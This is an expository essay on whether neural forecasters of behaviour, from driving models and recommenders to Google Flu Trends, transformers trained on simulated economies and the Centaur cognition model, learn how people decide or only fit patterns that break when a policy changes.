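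The forecasters did react more to relevant road users. Deleting them changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across the models, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. Some of this difference is hard to interpret, since the recorded path may no longer be the right answer once a relevant car has gone. After deleting irrelevant vehicles, Roelofs and colleagues also found forecasts that broke the rules of the road. They suggest that the models had partly used other cars to work out where the road was. A forecaster can do this without predicting what those cars' drivers will do.

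Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that people who look irrelevant one at a time may matter together. The labels also miss indirect influence. For example, an elderly pedestrian may cause a second person to step aside, and this may make a third slow down. Nobody can replay a real street without the elderly pedestrian, so Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 walkers and measured the true effect of removing each one:

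$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y - y_{-i} \rVert.$$

Here $y$ is the path of the person of interest, $y_{-i}$ is that person's path when walker $i$ is absent, and the bars stand for the average distance between the two. The forecasters' average error in predicting these effects was below 0.05 for irrelevant walkers, between 0.33 and 0.72 for walkers with a direct influence, and between 0.35 and 0.72 for those with an indirect influence. One of the strongest forecasters systematically underestimated the effects, especially the indirect ones. So these models' main weakness was underestimating the influence of relevant walkers. However, the simulated walkers followed simple collision-avoidance rules, and real people might be easier or harder to predict.

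Newer models differ somewhat. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained to imitate recorded drivers, one trained by trial and error in a simulator, and SMART, a recent model that forecasts many vehicles at once. Probes were trained to predict from each model's internal state where surrounding vehicles would be one to four seconds later. For all three models, these probes did better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw inputs, and SMART kept its advantage best at four seconds.

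A linear probe on raw inputs is a sensible baseline, but a stricter one would assume that every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading. The probe may be bad at calculating that path, so a network could beat it by calculating the path well, without knowing anything about drivers. The imitation model's advantage grew most for vehicles going straight or without a clear type of movement, and remained much smaller for turning vehicles, whose drivers' plans matter more.

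Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They changed the activations for another vehicle, either to make its predicted path cross that of the car being driven or to correct a wrong prediction. They read the car's plan with a second probe, and it changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained in simulation and 40 of 64 for SMART. This is better evidence than the earlier attribution scores that the models respond to other vehicles. But when they removed all other traffic, the first two models left the road more often, although driving should have become easier. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

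### What tastes and life records reveal

Recommender systems have more evidence of lasting traits, because they may see hundreds of choices by the same person. A typical system represents each user as a list of numbers, or *user vector*, and adjusts the numbers to predict which items the user will choose or how the user will rate them. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) tested whether a linear classifier could predict users' gender and age from the vectors of a recommender trained without that information. The classifier chose the correct age bracket, out of seven, for up to 44.9 per cent of users, compared with 34.7 per cent for always choosing the largest bracket.

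The vectors therefore contain some information about age, but always guessing the largest bracket is a weak baseline. Predicting age directly from what people watch would be a fairer one. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) used only the lists of films that a system recommended, sometimes with information about the films' content. Its best accuracy for age was 46.5 per cent, slightly above the score from user vectors. It reached 76.4 per cent for gender and 21.4 per cent for occupation, which had 21 categories. According to *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013), earlier work had predicted gender from film ratings alone with 80 per cent accuracy. These studies differ in their data and methods, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that user vectors reveal more about age or gender than the choices themselves do.

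A recommender might represent only tastes. If older people watch more westerns, a number that measures interest in westerns will predict age, even if the system has no separate representation of age. Deleting the information about age would help show whether the system's recommendations depend on it.

*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) does something similar to protect privacy. During training, a second network learns to predict an attribute such as gender from the user vector, while the recommender learns to make that prediction difficult and still give good recommendations. Afterwards, a new network is trained to predict the attribute, to measure how much information remains. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extends the method to gender and age together,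 and reports that stronger removal caused only a marginal drop in performance. A recommender can evidently do nearly as well with much less of this information. An ordinary recommender might still use it, since the method trains a different recommender instead of deleting the information from a finished one.

The Danish model life2vec uses much broader records. In 2023 Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues described how they turned national registers into sequences of life events, including diagnoses, jobs, incomes and changes of address. They trained a transformer to fill in missing parts of these sequences and to detect when events were out of order, then trained it further to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within about four years. Its predictions were around 11 per cent better than those of the best of the other methods they tried, some of which used the same records.

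That comparison is a minimum test of the forecast, and life2vec passed it, but the result does not show what the model represents about a person. The researchers found directions in its activations for features such as sex and type of job, but the records state these directly, as the driving model's input states the route. The representations of whole people also came from the version trained to predict death, and that training favors arranging people by risk.

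Personality was a better test, because the registers don't record it. The researchers trained the model further on some people's answers to an extraversion questionnaire, and it predicted other people's answers moderately well. So a record of jobs, income and illness contains some evidence of how outgoing a person is. But this further training used personality labels, so the result doesn't show that the model represented extraversion when it had only learned to complete life records. Testing that would require probing the earlier version and comparing the probe with a simple classifier that used age, sex, occupation and income.

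### Markets without names

In financial markets, a predictor usually can't tell which orders to buy or sell came from the same person, because public data feeds don't name the traders. MarS, a market simulator that Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, includes a transformer that predicts the next order from recent orders and the state of the market. The researchers tested whether simulated prices had the statistical patterns of real ones and reacted realistically to large trades. Companies such as Nubank and Visa have trained related models on card payment records, which do link purchases to a customer or card. They have judged these models mainly by how well they support business forecasts.

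No published study appears to have probed a model of order flow to see whether it distinguishes kinds of trader, such as pension funds and speculators. Good forecasts would not show that it does, because a model could learn a pattern in the orders without representing the traders who cause it. In real markets, for example, purchases tend to follow purchases, and this pattern can last for thousands of trades. It may arise because large investors split a big order into many small ones to avoid moving the price, or because traders copy each other.

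Suppose that after ten purchases in a row, the next order is a purchase 70 per cent of the time. A model could learn this number without representing either one large buyer or a crowd of imitators. If a regulator suspended the account behind the first purchase, a single buyer's purchases would stop, while imitators might carry on for a while. In 2015 Bence Tóth and colleagues used London Stock Exchange data that identified the brokers, and found that purchases tend to follow purchases mostly because of order splitting, in which a trader breaks a large order into smaller ones. To show this they needed the brokers' identities, which a model trained on a public feed doesn't have.

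Regulators have the labels that a probe would need. After the brief American market crash of May 2010, Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records to sort the accounts in one futures market into six groups by how much they traded and what positions they held. A researcher could use such records to test whether a model's activations reveal which group placed an order. The baseline for this test should include the order's size and timing and the run of purchases or sales before it, since high-frequency traders would be easy to recognise from speed alone.

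### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a forecaster of behaviour that worked well and then failed. Official American figures on flu took a week or two to appear, and Google hoped to estimate them sooner from what people were searching for. In 2009 Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described how they had tested 50 million common search terms against past figures and kept the 45 that together gave the best fit. The model was very simple:

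$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches that use the chosen terms, $\varepsilon$ is an error term, and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ means $\log(p/(1-p))$. On data not used to fit the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

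The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached roughly double the official figures. David Lazer and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

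Google's engineers blamed the error in 2012–13 mainly on heavy news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 3 per cent of people have flu, and that in a given week 40 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else search for it. The share of people searching is then

$$0.03 \times 0.40 + 0.97 \times 0.01 = 2.17\%.$$

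If alarming news raises the second rate from 1 to 3 per cent, the share rises to 4.11 per cent. A forecaster that still uses the old rates will estimate that about 8 per cent of people are ill, although the number of cases hasn't changed.

Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if people were no sicker or more worried. The researchers could not fully separate the causes, partly because Google had never published the 45 search terms.

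They also thought the model had been fragile from the start. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to fit by coincidence. Searches for high-school basketball, for instance, rise and fall with the flu season, and Ginsberg and colleagues had found that they fitted well. Such coincidences would help explain why the model missed a spring outbreak, but they explain its winter overestimates less well. Each explanation probably accounts for part of the failure.

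The failure resembles the one Lucas described, though no government had changed a policy. People's searches depended on the news and on what the search engine showed them, and the model accounted for neither. A model that represented why people search, and that also had the news as an input, might have predicted that healthy people would look up flu after a frightening report.

Forecasters found a simpler remedy. Lazer and colleagues showed that the official figures from a few weeks earlier gave better estimates than Google's model, and that combining the two was better still. In 2015 Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou re-estimated the weight of each search term every week from the previous two years of data. Their estimates were much more accurate than Google's. Like the adjustments made by the forecasters Lucas described, this method reacts only after people's behaviour has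 changed.

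## Whether neural forecasters survive a policy change in simulated economies

Economists can't observe what would have happened in the same period under a different policy. Similarly, nobody could rerun the winter of 2012–13 with Google's old search engine to find out how much of the error in Google's flu estimates came from changes to the search engine. In a simulated economy, researchers can observe both outcomes. They specify how people decide, generate data under one policy and train a network on it. Then they change the policy, recalculate how the same people would behave, and compare the network's forecasts with the new data.

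Several of these tests use a New Keynesian economy, a standard model in which firms adjust their prices slowly, so the central bank's interest rate affects output as well as inflation. A simple textbook version has three equations:

$$y_t = E_t[y_{t+1}] - (i_t - E_t[\pi_{t+1}] - r_t),$$
$$\pi_t = \beta E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \kappa y_t + u_t, \qquad i_t = \phi \pi_t + v_t.$$

$y$ is output relative to its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation and $i$ is the interest rate. The equation for $y$ describes households, which spend less when the interest rate is high compared with the inflation they expect. The equation for $\pi$ describes firms, which raise prices when demand is strong or they expect inflation. The central bank's policy is $\phi$, the strength of its reaction to inflation. The shocks $r$, $u$ and $v$ affect households' spending, firms' costs and the interest rate.

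Suppose that 80 per cent of a spending shock remains each quarter, and that $\beta = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. Solving the equations for people who know the policy gives

$$\pi_t = \frac{0.1}{0.0416 + 0.1(\phi - 0.8)}\; r_t.$$

A shock of one percentage point raises inflation by 0.90 points if $\phi = 1.5$ but by only 0.38 points if $\phi = 3$, although households and firms have the same preferences in both cases.

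### A transformer in a New Keynesian economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer on data from simulated New Keynesian economies and tested it on parameters not in the training data. Over 50 simulated periods, its forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate nearly matched the true values, but were slightly less extreme at the highest peaks and lowest troughs.

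The transformer did less well at tracing the effects of a single shock. It usually got the direction right at first and the rough size right later, but in between its forecasts swung up and down and sometimes changed sign. In the textbook version above, the effect of a spending shock shrinks by a fifth each quarter and never changes sign. The forecasts may have swung because new shocks arrived in every period of the training data, so the network was trained on few examples of one shock with no others after it.

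For comparison, Gupta and Imas fitted a linear reduced-form model to the same kind of data. Its mean squared error was about ten times the transformer's, so its typical error was about three times as large. It also greatly overstated the immediate effects of shocks.

The two forecasters did not have the same information, however. The transformer received the economy's parameters and the latest shocks, while the linear model had only past values of the variables. This difference alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. Suppose a variable keeps half its value each quarter and then receives a new shock. A forecaster given the shock can predict the variable exactly, while one without it will have a mean squared error of at least 75 per cent of the variable's variance, however well it models people's behaviour.

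The economist who writes as whymacro makes a more basic objection in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*. A model of this kind is a function of its parameters and past shocks, so the transformer had everything it needed to calculate the answer. Learning that function is an achievement and could help economists solve difficult models. But the parameters include people's preferences, which forecasters in a real economy aren't given. The transformer received them as inputs, so it did not have to infer anything about people, just as the driving model did not have to infer the route it was given.

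The test parameters also came from the same distribution as the training parameters. According to whymacro, both the forecasts and the responses to shocks got worse when Apoorva Lal tried parameters further outside that range. Gupta and Imas conclude that transformers weaken the practical force of Lucas's critique for policies close to familiar ones but do not abolish it.

### What beating a Kalman filter means

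In response to such comments, Gupta and Imas trained another transformer that received only past values of the observed variables. It had a substantially lower mean squared error than a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. The filter assumes that a hidden state $x$ and the measurements $y$ follow

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + q_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + r_t,$$

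where $q$ and $r$ are now random disturbances to the state and the measurements. Before each measurement the filter predicts the state, writing the prediction as $\hat x_t^-$. It then corrects the prediction according to how surprising the measurement is:

$$\hat x_t = \hat x_t^- + K_t\,(y_t - H \hat x_t^-).$$

The weight $K_t$ depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement. If the filter predicts 2, the measurement is 3, and both are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 2.5.

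No forecaster with the same data can have a lower expected squared error than the filter when the economy is linear, the disturbances have a normal distribution, and the filter has the right values for $F$, $H$ and the size of the disturbances. If a transformer beats the filter by a wide margin, at least one of these conditions must have failed. Gupta and Imas acknowledge that their filter did not match the design of the New Keynesian economy. According to whymacro, the data for this comparison came from a different model, whose coefficients drifted over time, and the filter had only one sequence to learn them from. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the transformer would handle a change of policy.

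*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) compared transformers with a filter that had the right equations. Each transformer was trained on thousands of randomly generated linear systems and tested on new ones. The transformers' predictions came closer to the filter's as they received more past data, but did not beat them. When Akram and Vikalo withheld all the system's parameters, the transformer did poorly on systems with eight hidden variables. On systems with two, it came close to a filter that still had the parameters, so it must have inferred something equivalent from the data.

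This ability would help a forecaster in an unfamiliar economy. But $F$ would be a reduced-form relation there, so even a network that inferred it perfectly would still need information about how it changes with the policy.

The size of a transformer's advantage also depends on how wrong the filter's assumptions are. In *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network*, Snellman (2026) used both methods to estimate a hidden factor behind five noisy variables, after training on 800 periods of data. When the data were linear and normal, the transformer's mean squared error was 38 per cent higher than the filter's. On three processes where the filter had the wrong form, the transformer's error was 33 to 45 per cent lower. On two more complicated processes, the results varied too much to favour either method. The transformer's lower errors were partly due to the filter, because Snellman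 used the filter's estimates to guide the transformer's training.

A more informative test of policy change would compare the transformer with two filters, using one fitted to data from the old policy as the lower benchmark and one built from the correct solution under the new policy as the upper. The transformer's place between them would show how much of the public's response it had captured.

### Training on one policy or several

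In DSGE-Gym, a benchmark released in July 2026, Xu compared the same types of network after training on narrow and varied data. DSGE stands for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium, a family of structural models that includes the New Keynesian economy. Both training sets contained 5,000 quarters. The narrow set came from one policy. In the varied set, 3,000 quarters had shocks one to five times the usual size, and the other 2,000 came from four alternative policies.

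Xu tested the networks on forecasts one quarter ahead under a new policy. The table gives the errors as multiples of each variable's standard deviation under the old policy. A forecaster that always predicted the average would score about 1 without a policy change. In the basic economy, models trained and tested under the old policy scored between 0.004 and 0.08.

| Economy | New policy | Transformer, narrow | Transformer, varied | Linear, narrow | Linear, varied |
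|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | More government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| New Keynesian | Stronger reaction to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Two household types | Taxes react more to debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Two countries | Interest rates react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Unemployment | Higher benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 | 5.68 | 0.02 |
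| Climate | Higher carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 | 6.69 | 0.11 |
| Firm entry | Cheaper to start a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 | 18.88 | 0.03 |
| European Central Bank model | Stronger reaction to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

After narrow training, errors were huge where the new policy moved the economy to levels outside the training data, as when cheaper entry raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, but small where the policy kept the economy close to its old path. A stronger reaction to inflation led to small errors because, in the textbook model, it makes inflation vary less, so the economy seldom leaves the range in the training data.

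Those errors also look smaller than they are because they are measured in standard deviations from before the policy change. If the new policy cut the variation in inflation by as much as in the textbook example, an error of 0.19 old standard deviations would be about 0.45 new ones. The forecaster could then be missing a good deal of the remaining variation in inflation.

### Unfamiliar numbers and changed behaviour

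A large error after a policy change looks like Lucas's critique at work, but the basic economy had a simpler problem. The new policy raised the normal level of government spending from 0.20 to 0.25, where total output is about 1. Under the old policy, the standard deviation of spending was

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2}} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The new normal level was therefore about ten standard deviations above the old one. The narrow data contained no values that high, so a network trained on it might have failed even if people had responded to spending exactly as before.

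Xu's other tests support this reading. With the policy unchanged but shocks five times their usual size, the transformer's error in the basic economy was 3.82, higher than under the new policy. In the European Central Bank model, which has 230 variables, the error was 3.53. Xu's version of that model is exactly linear, so the people in it react to bigger shocks in the same way, only in proportion to their size.

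Part of the error may also come from mispredicting the government's behaviour. Under the old policy, 90 per cent of any departure from normal spending remained after a quarter. A forecaster that had learned this rule perfectly would predict that spending of 0.25 would start falling back towards 0.20, by about 2.2 per cent in the next quarter. Its spending forecast would then be off by nearly one standard deviation, before counting any mistake about households or firms.

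The linear regression's results make it doubtful that varied training taught the networks how people decide. After varied training, the regression beat the transformer in all eight economies, even though it used one fixed set of weights for every policy and could not infer what people expected. In the basic economy, training on several levels of spending may have taught it only that spending tends to stay near its current level.

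The task also removed much of the difficulty that Lucas described. The inputs included the coming quarter's shocks and households' current consumption and work, which already reflected their response to the new policy. Forecasters therefore only had to predict how the economy would develop after people had adapted, not how people would respond to the policy change.

One of the four alternative policies in the varied data was the same one used in the test. Xu discloses this and interprets the gain as the value of data that a structural model can supply but historical data can't. The release includes a version that withholds the tested policy, but Xu has not yet reported results from it. A further control would vary the training data without using economic theory, to separate the benefit of the theory from the benefit of variety.

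A forecasting error can be small one quarter ahead but large over the longer periods policymakers care about. Under the new spending policy, 97 per cent of a departure from normal remains after one quarter, while a forecaster still following the old rule would predict 90 per cent. After three years, 69 per cent remains, but the forecaster would predict 28 per cent. Xu has also released tests of longer forecasts, again without results.

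More varied training data can even make forecasts less accurate. In the European Central Bank model, it raised the transformer's error from 0.16 to 0.25. Xu attributes this to the network's limited capacity being spread over a wider range of data.

Xu takes the idea of broad coverage from Andreas Schaab and Simon Scheidegger's *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), which uses it for a different purpose. Their network is given the rules for how the economy moves, rather than learning them from data, and is trained to find decisions that satisfy the model's conditions for optimal choice, including in rare and hypothetical situations. It learns people's decision rules because its training objective contains those conditions. The predictors in DSGE-Gym were trained without such an objective.

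### Simulated economies as training data for real forecasts

Real economies provide far less variety than a simulator. Chib, Tan and Zhang had only 231 quarters of American data for training in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2026), so they added simulated data from the Smets–Wouters model, a well-known structural model of the American economy. After fitting the model to data from 1947 to 1959, they drew 10,000 plausible sets of parameters and simulated 1,000 quarters with each. Every training batch was 90 per cent simulated and 10 per cent real.

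They trained seven small transformers, one for each of seven variables such as inflation and hours worked. Each forecast which of ten ranges its variable would fall into next quarter. On the 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025, the transformers were at least as accurate for every variable as a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all of them. For most variables, they also gave the actual outcomes higher probabilities. Reducing the influence of the data from simulated households and firms made these forecasts of the real economy worse overall.

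The study, first released in December 2025, did not test a change of policy. Its simulated economies had different policies, because the Smets–Wouters parameters include the central bank's reaction to inflation, but these covered only the range that looked plausible from the data up to 1959. In a discussion of the first version, whymacro noted that the transformers did well at predicting that interest rates would stay near zero, but missed when this would end and underestimated how fast the Federal Reserve would then raise them. They also gave a high probability to extreme deflation just before inflation surged. One episode is not enough to tell how much these errors came from unusual shocks, the public's response or the Federal Reserve's own behaviour.

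Training on simulated people is risky if real people decide differently. In the earlier model of prices and money, the new policy lowers the coefficient from 1.82 to 1.11 for far-sighted people but leaves it unchanged for people who act out of habit. If a network is trained on simulations of far-sighted people but real people act out of habit, its forecasts will be 39 per cent too low, and a network trained only on the old data would have done better. Xu similarly warns that simulated data are most useful where there are no real data to check them against.

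### Telling a decision rule from a learned range

Even with accurate simulations, a network might learn only what happens under the policies in its training data. The number of policies may matter. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports experiments on transformers that had to work out a numerical relation from examples in their input. Transformers trained on up to about 64 relations did as well as possible on those, but could not handle new ones. Small transformers began to handle new relations when trained on roughly 2,900. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a similar transition still occurred when the training tasks had more structure.

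Xu's varied training set contained only a handful of policies. A policy described by one or two numbers may need far fewer examples than those numerical relations did. Still, good results on one of these few policies are weak evidence that a network could handle others.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that makes good enough decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of what produces its data. This gives some reason to expect that training on a much wider range of policies would help. However, the theorem concerns agents that choose actions, so it does not apply directly to a forecaster scored on a few policies.

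Withholding some policies from training would test whether a network generalizes to new ones, but the choice of policies matters. In the money model, the coefficient relating prices to money is $1/(1 - a\mu)$, where $a$ measures how strongly expectations affect prices and $\mu$ is the policy. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and the training data omit policies between 0.6 and 0.8. A straight line between the coefficients at those two points gives 1.55 at $\mu = 0.7$, close to the true value of 1.54, so almost any smooth curve through those points would pass the test.

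Withholding all values of $\mu$ below 0.5 is a harder test. If the bank fully reverses each increase in money, so that $\mu = 0$, the correct coefficient is 1, but a straight line through the coefficients at 0.5 and 0.6 gives 0.86. At $\mu = -0.9$, where the bank follows an increase with a large cut, the correct coefficient is 0.69 and the line gives almost zero. A network that got these cases right would have learned more than a local trend, though it might still have found the right curve without representing preferences.

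To test whether a network represents preferences, researchers would have to vary them too. Xu's varied training set for the basic economy changed the shocks and the policy but kept households' preferences fixed, so a network could build them into its weights without representing them as a variable. Gupta and Imas varied the parameters in their first experiment but supplied them as inputs, so a probe might only recover those inputs. Chib and colleagues' transformers look more suitable, because people's preferences differed between the simulated economies and were not supplied as inputs. A probe could test whether the activations carry information about those preferences, if recent data contain enough evidence to infer them.

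The money model allows a sharper version. Take one economy where $a = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.6$, and another where $a = 0.6$ and $\mu = 0.5$. The coefficient is 1.43 in both, although people in the second economy give more weight to the future. Both central banks then announce that $\mu$ will be 0.9, a policy absent from the training data. The correct coefficients become 1.82 and 2.17, respectively. A network that relied on the recent relation between prices and money would still forecast 1.43 for both economies. A network that had learned a single curve for all people would also forecast the same coefficient for both, though not necessarily 1.43.

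A probe for $a$ would need a strict baseline, because anyone can calculate $a$ from $\mu$ and the old coefficient. Steering would be more informative. If a direction in the activations represents $a$, moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 should raise the forecast coefficient from 1.82 to 2.17 when the announced policy is 0.9, but only from 1.11 to 1.14 when it is 0.2. We would not expect this pattern from a direction that represented only "higher prices". If the pattern also held for withheld policies, it would be good evidence that the network had learned how people's concern for the future combines with policy to determine their behavior.

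## Whether models of human choice carry over to new situations

Researchers can't set the preferences of real people as they can those of simulated households, but they can fit a model to the choices people made in one situation and test it on choices made in another. Laboratory experiments suit this test because the experimenter explains the new situation in advance, so participants don't have to learn its rules from experience.

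### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, ran such a test on a simple kind of choice. Participants stated what certain payment they would find as good as a given lottery, such as a 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars and otherwise nothing. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from a single study across different countries.

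The researchers compared two economic theories with two machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory, in the version they used, has one parameter, which measures how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. It values a lottery that pays $z_1$ with probability $p$ and $z_2$ otherwise at

$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1 - w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$

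where $v$ is the subjective value of an amount of money. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, a 10 per cent chance counts as if it were 21 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance as if it were 79. The machine-learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries. Neither starts with any idea of how people value lotteries.

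When the training and test data came from the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was on average only 6 per cent higher than the random forest's. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) takes such narrow gaps as a sign that the theories miss few regularities in this kind of data.

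The researchers then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the new group itself:

$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{\text{error of the model fitted elsewhere}}{\text{lowest error of any model fitted to the new group}}.$$

A value of 1 means that a model lost no accuracy when trained on other people's data. The values between the 5th and 95th percentiles ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models could carry over almost perfectly, but in bad cases the forest did much worse than prospect theory.

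The forest had trouble mainly with unfamiliar lotteries, especially when all the lotteries in its training data had the same two prizes. It predicted unfamiliar people's valuations about as well as prospect theory did. In the study of 30 countries, 29 groups valued the same 27 lotteries and the other group valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues used only these groups, the methods' raw errors were almost indistinguishable, although a smaller gap remained on the normalised measure.

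An example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose one group values a 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory can fit this by giving an amount $z$ the value $z^{0.58}$, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting 3 dollars for everything. If a second group values the same lottery at 4 dollars, both predictions are wrong by a dollar. But for a lottery that pays 20 dollars with probability 0.1 and 10 dollars otherwise, the theory predicts about 10.90 dollars, while the tree still predicts 3 dollars, even though the lottery pays at least 10 dollars.

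Prospect theory carried over better because it specifies how a person's valuation depends on the prizes and the odds, which is part of a decision rule. The random forest was a rather weak comparison, though, because it received three numbers per lottery and can never predict a value outside the range of answers in its training data. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap. A language model trained on a lot of text about money and gambling might do better in unfamiliar situations.

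### Centaur

The best-known attempt to build such a model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They turned 160 psychology experiments into text, giving the instructions and then what each participant saw, chose and received on every trial. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the participants' choices, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

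They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. For each model, the table shows the typical probability, as a percentage, that it gave to the choice a person actually made. This is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the model's average loss.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64 | 56 | 57 |
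| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| Slot machines with three options | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| Logical reasoning | 19 | 15 | none |

Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. The second test changed the cover story, replacing the spaceships in the training data with magic carpets. The third used a slot-machine task with three options. This was a fairly small change, because the training data, Psych-101, already included slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three. The cognitive model was also a weak comparison in that test, where guessing would score 33%. The fourth test covered logical reasoning, a domain the researchers had deliberately excluded from the training data.

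The comparison between Centaur and the cognitive models was somewhat unequal. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant and test it on that person's remaining choices, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Here, both Centaur and the cognitive models had to predict people whose data they had not been fitted to, but Centaur could infer a person's habits from the earlier choices in the text.

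Using those habits can improve predictions a lot. Suppose a participant choosing between two options repeats the previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster that uses only this habit will assign the participant's choices a typical probability of $0.8^{0.8} \times 0.2^{0.2} \approx 0.61$, without any information about what the options are. The cognitive models averaged 57 per cent across familiar experiments, although those experiments varied in difficulty and in the number of options.

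### Taking the task away

Several critics suspected that Centaur relied on such habits. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could beat the cognitive models even when it was given no task. On other tasks, it underperformed once they removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on three altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions, another removed everything except the sequence of keys the participant pressed, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and in two tasks when it had only the sequence of keys.

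The "J" test resembles the announcement of a new interest-rate rule, since someone told to press J every time would presumably do so. But the choices in the text came from people who had received the ordinary instructions, so the participant soon pressed other keys. A good forecaster would then conclude that this person was ignoring the instruction. Centaur's forecast for the first choice, before any such evidence, would therefore be more informative than its average over the whole record.

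The result with the key sequences alone is harder to dismiss, because Centaur had no information about the options or the rewards. Its success in two tasks must therefore have come from patterns in the sequence. Centaur doesn't ignore the task, since its predictions were significantly better with the original text in every comparison. But some of its advantage over the cognitive models comes from these patterns, which are weak evidence of how people would respond to a new situation.

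### Predicting a participant and simulating one

A model that predicts each choice from a person's real earlier choices may behave quite differently when it has to predict from its own earlier outputs. Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays more often for 50 rounds, then the second does, and the person switches after round 53. A model that always predicts the previous choice will be right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch machines when it generates the choices itself.

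Namazova and colleagues found something similar with Centaur. In a task like this one, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did, but it adapted less well to the change when it ran on its own, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur directly with people.

Their second test used human data from the horizon task, in which participants have either one or six free choices between two machines. The task was designed to measure whether people adjust how much they experiment to the number of choices left. People with six choices experiment more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur's choices showed no such difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in this task (54.1 against 52.8) and sought information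 to a similar degree. The two findings may be compatible, since Centaur could experiment as much as people do on average without adjusting to the number of choices left.

A third test used a task that was not in Centaur's training data: sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur kept using old rules after they had changed, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people did. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better and behaved more like people.

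### What remains of the claims for Centaur

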